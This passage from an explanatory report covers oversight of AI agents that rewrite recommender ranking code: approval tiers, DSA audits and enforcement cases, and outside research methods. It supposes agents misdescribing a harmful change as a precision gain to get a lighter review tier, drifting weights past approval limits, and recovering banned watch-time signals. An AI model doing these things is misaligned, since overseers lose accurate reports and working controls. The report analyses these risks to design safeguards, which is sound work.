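where $p$ is the chance of a fault, $r$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, $h$ the harm it would do and $c$ the cost of the review. Suppose one change in 200 is faulty, reviewers catch half the faults and a review costs $50. If a fault would waste $1,000 of computing time, the review saves $2.50 on average and isn't worth doing. If a fault would cause $1 million of damage, the review saves $2,500.

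For a training objective, $h$ can be impossible to estimate because the harm may be something the service doesn't measure, such as lost sleep. The calculation therefore supports automatic approval only where the company understands what could go wrong. One reasonable scheme would be:

| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| A rewrite with a machine-checked proof, or a setting moved within a range that people approved | Automatic, with random checks afterwards |
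| A rewrite supported only by tests, or a new infrastructure algorithm | The code's owner, before release |
| A new ranking model | Automatic for a small, short live test, and a person before launch |
| A training objective, a guardrail, a permission or an agent's own checks | A person outside the team that benefits, before any user sees it |

At Google, code owners rejected many of ECO's edits that had passed automated validation, which is a reason to keep people involved when tests are the only other check. For the automatic tier, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

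The optimiser shouldn't choose the tier, because it might describe the switch to seconds as a gain in precision and class it with harmless settings. A program can instead assign the tier based on the files and formulas a change touches, and treat any edit to the ranking formula as a possible change of objective.

Approved ranges also need a fixed starting point. If an agent may change a weight by up to 5% at a time without approval, twenty 5% increases multiply it by $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65. If the company measures the 5% from the last value a person approved, the agent needs approval to move the weight more than 5% from that value.

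## Outside audits and legal duties

The company that owns a program optimiser usually decides what it may change, approves the results and keeps the records. In the European Union, the largest services must also let outsiders check some of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the Digital Services Act, places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

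### The duties, applied to automated changes

| Article | Duty | What it means for an agent that edits ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain a recommender's main parameters and their relative importance in the terms and conditions | The company has to update the explanation when an important signal changes |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before deploying certain new functions | The yearly assessment has to cover the ranking system the agent produced |
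| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Measures can include testing and adapting the recommender |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Auditors can ask for records of the agent's changes |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | The agent must not bring personal data into that version |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | Results of live tests can be among the data |

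Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict, for example, a person's tastes. Article 27 sets a disclosure duty for platforms, and a separate EU regulation from 2019 set a similar one for search engines.

An automated change to the code can make a company's published explanation of how it ranks content wrong. When the agent in the earlier example switched watch time from minutes to seconds, the "not interested" button lost almost all its influence. If the terms and conditions had listed the button as a main parameter, they would have misled users from then on. A company could guard against this by recalculating how much each signal contributes after every launch and alerting the legal team when their order of importance changes.

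### How the yearly audit works

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, requires the company to give the auditor access to its data, staff, computer systems and test environments. The auditor examines the relevant algorithms and tests the company's internal controls. The auditor has to test the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.

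The audit rules account for systems that keep changing. When auditors rely on a sample, they must consider relevant changes to the service during the year. In an explanatory passage, the Commission also advises auditors to design suitable tests for personalised systems that are repeatedly updated. The passage mentions recommenders built on language models, but not language models that rewrite a recommender.

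An auditor's chance of finding a harmful change depends heavily on how they choose which changes to examine. Suppose an agent launched 1,000 changes in a year and ten were harmful. If the auditor picks 60 at random, there is a 46% chance that the sample includes at least one harmful change. If all ten were among the 100 changes that affected the training objective, and the auditor picks 60 at random from those 100, the chance rises to over 99.9%. The auditor still has to recognise the harmful change, but a record of which formulas each change touched makes it much easier to know where to look.

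A less obvious weakness is that the audit criteria build on benchmarks supplied by the company. KernelEvolve has a somewhat similar weakness, because its language model generates the inputs for its own tests. If the company meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion is "positive with comments". In the earlier example of a feed that led some users to lose forty minutes of sleep, every launch met every guardrail, so the company's benchmarks would have shown nothing wrong. The European Commission requires auditors to judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately, so a good auditor might ask about late-night use, but would have to think of the question first.

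Companies publish their risk assessments and audit reports, though they may remove confidential information. An audit's overall opinion is not very informative, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes it negative. Readers interested in ranking changes need the conclusions on Articles 27, 34, 35 and 38.

### When a change needs an assessment in advance

Article 34 requires an assessment "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The Act defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact", so the requirement is hard to apply to an agent that works in small steps.

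Suppose an agent launches forty changes in a year, and each raises late-night use among teenagers by 0.5%. No single change looks critical, but together they raise it by about 22%.

The company clearly has to cover the resulting recommender in its next yearly assessment. The law has at least three plausible readings on whether the company should also have made an assessment before any of the forty launches.

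- **Each change counts separately.** In ordinary language, a functionality is something a service can do, such as autoplay or a chat tool. Moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't fit that description. The yearly assessment would also have little purpose if every adjustment needed its own.
- **The series counts as one change.** Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by splitting a large redesign into forty pieces. The difficulty is that nobody knows at the first launch where the series will lead, so the company would need a limit on total drift that triggers an assessment.
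- **The optimiser counts.** The company makes one clear decision when it lets an agent edit the reward, and that decision affects all the later changes. Against this, users never see the optimiser, and the Act regulates services, not the tools that engineers use to build them.

The third reading seems too broad if it covers every optimiser. ECO makes Google's code run more efficiently and has no obvious connection to elections or children's health. An agent that writes YouTube's reward function, by contrast, is meant to change what people see. The third reading does have some support in the text of Article 34, which refers to risks from a service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems".

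The company first decides which functions need an assessment before launch. The auditor checks whether it chose correctly, possibly many months after the launch. If the Commission disagrees with the company, the EU's courts can make the final decision.

An investigation of X may clarify part of this. In January 2026 the Commission began to examine whether X had sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok chatbot functions that critically affected the platform's risks, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. Users had been able to make Grok undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender.

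That switch is much closer to what ranking agents do. However, the reports link the missing advance assessment to Grok's functions, not to the new recommender, so a decision might not settle whether replacing a ranking model triggers the duty. The case was still open in December 2026, when the legal scholar Vergnolle called it a critical stress test of the Act in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

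Until there is a decision, a cautious company could assess an optimiser before first use and record the limits the assessment is based on, such as which signals the agent may use and how far the service may drift from its starting point. Any change beyond these limits would need a new assessment. The Act doesn't prescribe this method, but it would give an auditor specific limits to check.

### Changes, optimisers or combined effects

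An auditor has limited time, and there are good arguments for spending it on individual changes, on the optimiser or on the combined effect.

Reading individual changes is the surest way to find a specific mistake, such as the switch to seconds. It is practical even when there are many experiments, because few of them end in a launch. At AgentX's rate of ten launchable changes in three weeks, a small team could read the whole year's output of about 170. The team would still miss harm caused by the combined effect of many changes that are each acceptable.

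Auditing the optimiser and its evaluators takes less work than auditing each launch, and one finding can apply to hundreds of launches. For example, an auditor can discover that the evaluator ignores complaints before the optimiser selects a harmful change. The auditor can also submit test changes that a good evaluator should reject. The results may soon be out of date, because AgentX rewrites its agents' instructions and a company may replace the underlying language model several times between audits.

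Users experience the combined effect of all the changes a company launches. An auditor can estimate this effect without understanding the code by comparing users who received the changes with a holdback group that didn't. But the estimate comes after any harm is done, covers only what the company measures, and doesn't show which change to reverse.

For ranking objectives, it probably makes sense for auditors to start with the evaluators and the combined effect of the changes, then read the individual changes most likely to explain any harm. The audit rules allow this, since auditors may test algorithmic systems and examine samples. Auditors must also compare how the company dealt with risks before and after each protective measure. The rules don't require a similar comparison for ordinary ranking changes, which is a real gap when an agent makes hundreds of them.

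### Final decisions

The European Commission (2026) fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, in a final decision based partly on the company's risk assessments and on test purchases by an independent organisation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*, Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service, and had failed to assess properly whether its recommender could increase the spread of illegal products.

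The decision suggests that a generic paragraph about recommenders will not satisfy Article 34. For a company with a ranking agent, evidence about its own service would presumably include the agent's test results. Temu disagrees with the decision, saying that it concerns a 2024 assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

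Whatever its merits, that defence will become more common as services change faster. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and took 19 months to decide it, during which an agent working at AgentX's pace would have produced about 270 launchable changes. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's action plan, which includes an examination of the recommender, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). A separate investigation of Temu's recommenders was still open in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Temu fined $232 million for breaching EU rules* (2026).

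By 3 December 2026 the Commission had made preliminary findings in 20 cases but fined only three companies, according to *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report from inSüdthüringen. The other two were AliExpress, fined €550 million, and X, fined €120 million. The Decoder's account of the X fine mentions deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, but not ranking.

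### Preliminary findings on engagement

The Commission sets out a suspected breach in a preliminary finding, which the company can still contest. The findings against TikTok and Meta are the most relevant to training objectives.

In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company should, among other things, adapt its recommender. In November it added a preliminary finding about the "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which users who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. The finding covers both TikTok's risk assessment and its protective measures.

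Investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. They analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, and used internal documents. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission's preliminary view is that it hadn't analysed them properly and that its "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

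The suggested remedies would restrict what services may optimise for. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists giving more weight to users' stated preferences, testing the algorithm regularly and no longer using watch time as a recommendation signal. If a service had to follow the last suggestion, an agent like RecEvolve could no longer weight training examples by watch time, which was RecEvolve's most successful idea at Google.

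An agent could partly get around such a ban without anyone intending it. If it cannot use viewing time but can use the share of a video that someone finished, it can multiply that share by the video's length and recover almost the same number. So besides listing forbidden inputs, the company would have to check how closely the new reward follows viewing time and whether users who press "not interested" see fewer such videos.

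The Commission made similar demands of Meta in July 2026, when it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had an addictive design and called for recommendations driven less by engagement, according to Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*. A preliminary finding of 3 December concerned scam advertisements. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that, in the Commission's view, the risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. If that is right, a company can assess a risk every year for four years without the risk falling much.

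The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Read literally, the word "solely" would allow a reward made up of 99% watch time and 1% survey answers, and an optimiser scored on engagement would tend to keep the survey's share that low.

### Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to regulating individual changes. Services must make a new risk assessment before any "significant change" to their design or operation, though a series of changes too small to count as significant raises the same problem as in the EU. The regulator, Ofcom, also recommends that certain higher-risk services collect safety measurements when they test recommender changes on live users, which would add a guardrail to these A/B tests.

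China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to Kuaishou's agents. Companies must review their algorithms regularly, may not design them to make users addicted, and must let users switch off personalised recommendations. Services that can influence public opinion must also file information about their algorithms with the government, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, and update the filing within ten working days if this information changes. A new weight would probably not change the type of algorithm, so an agent could alter a feed considerably before the company had to update its filing.

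### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Researchers can study a recommender with test accounts. For example, they could create 100 new accounts and randomly choose half to linger on sad videos, while the others watch every video for equally long. If sad videos then make up 30% of the first group's feed and 6% of the second's, the random assignment means that lingering caused the difference. The researchers still would not know how many real users behave like this. If the service was testing another ranking model on 10% of users, about ten of the test accounts would also get that model without the researchers knowing.

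Donated data come from real people, who can install a browser extension or request a copy of their data under EU law. Such data show what users saw and did over months or years. But volunteers differ from other users, and their feeds reflect their own tastes as well as the algorithm. The Twitter audit described earlier reduced the influence of personal taste by comparing two rankings for the same people.

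Independent randomised studies, such as the browser-extension experiment on X described earlier, give good evidence of how a feed affects people, but they test the researchers' ranking, not a change the company made.

None of these methods can show which internal change caused an effect. Suppose researchers repeat the test-account study a month later and the share of sad videos has risen from 30% to 36%. If the effects simply add up, the rise is

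$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta_i + u,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the effect of the $i$-th launch that month and $u$ the effect of everything else, such as a new trend among people who make videos. With twelve launches, the researchers have one equation and thirteen unknowns. Measuring every day would narrow down the timing, but they don't know when each launch happened, and gradual rollouts blur the dates.

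A regulator doesn't always need to know why a feed is harmful. One official told reporters that the TikTok tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", according to Martin. That is reasonable for testing whether the feed is harmful and the safeguards work, but choosing a remedy is harder. To find out whether dropping viewing time would help, somebody has to compare feeds that use it with feeds that don't, and TikTok can do this far more easily than anyone outside.

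Companies' own experiments are therefore the most valuable evidence. Martin reports that an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg described a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users could show what the changes achieved, but leaving those users without the protection is an obvious ethical problem. One of them, a 16-year-old, took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing group averages can't establish whether the changes would have prevented his death.

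Article 40 lets approved researchers request such evidence if they study systemic risks, and the Commission's 2025 rules on access mention A/B test results as an example. Companies can ask for a request to be amended to protect trade secrets. Researchers' access was one of the grounds for X's fine, and Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* notes that the Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok on the same issue in October 2025. To separate the twelve launches, researchers would need the results of all twelve tests, including the dates and the measures that didn't improve.
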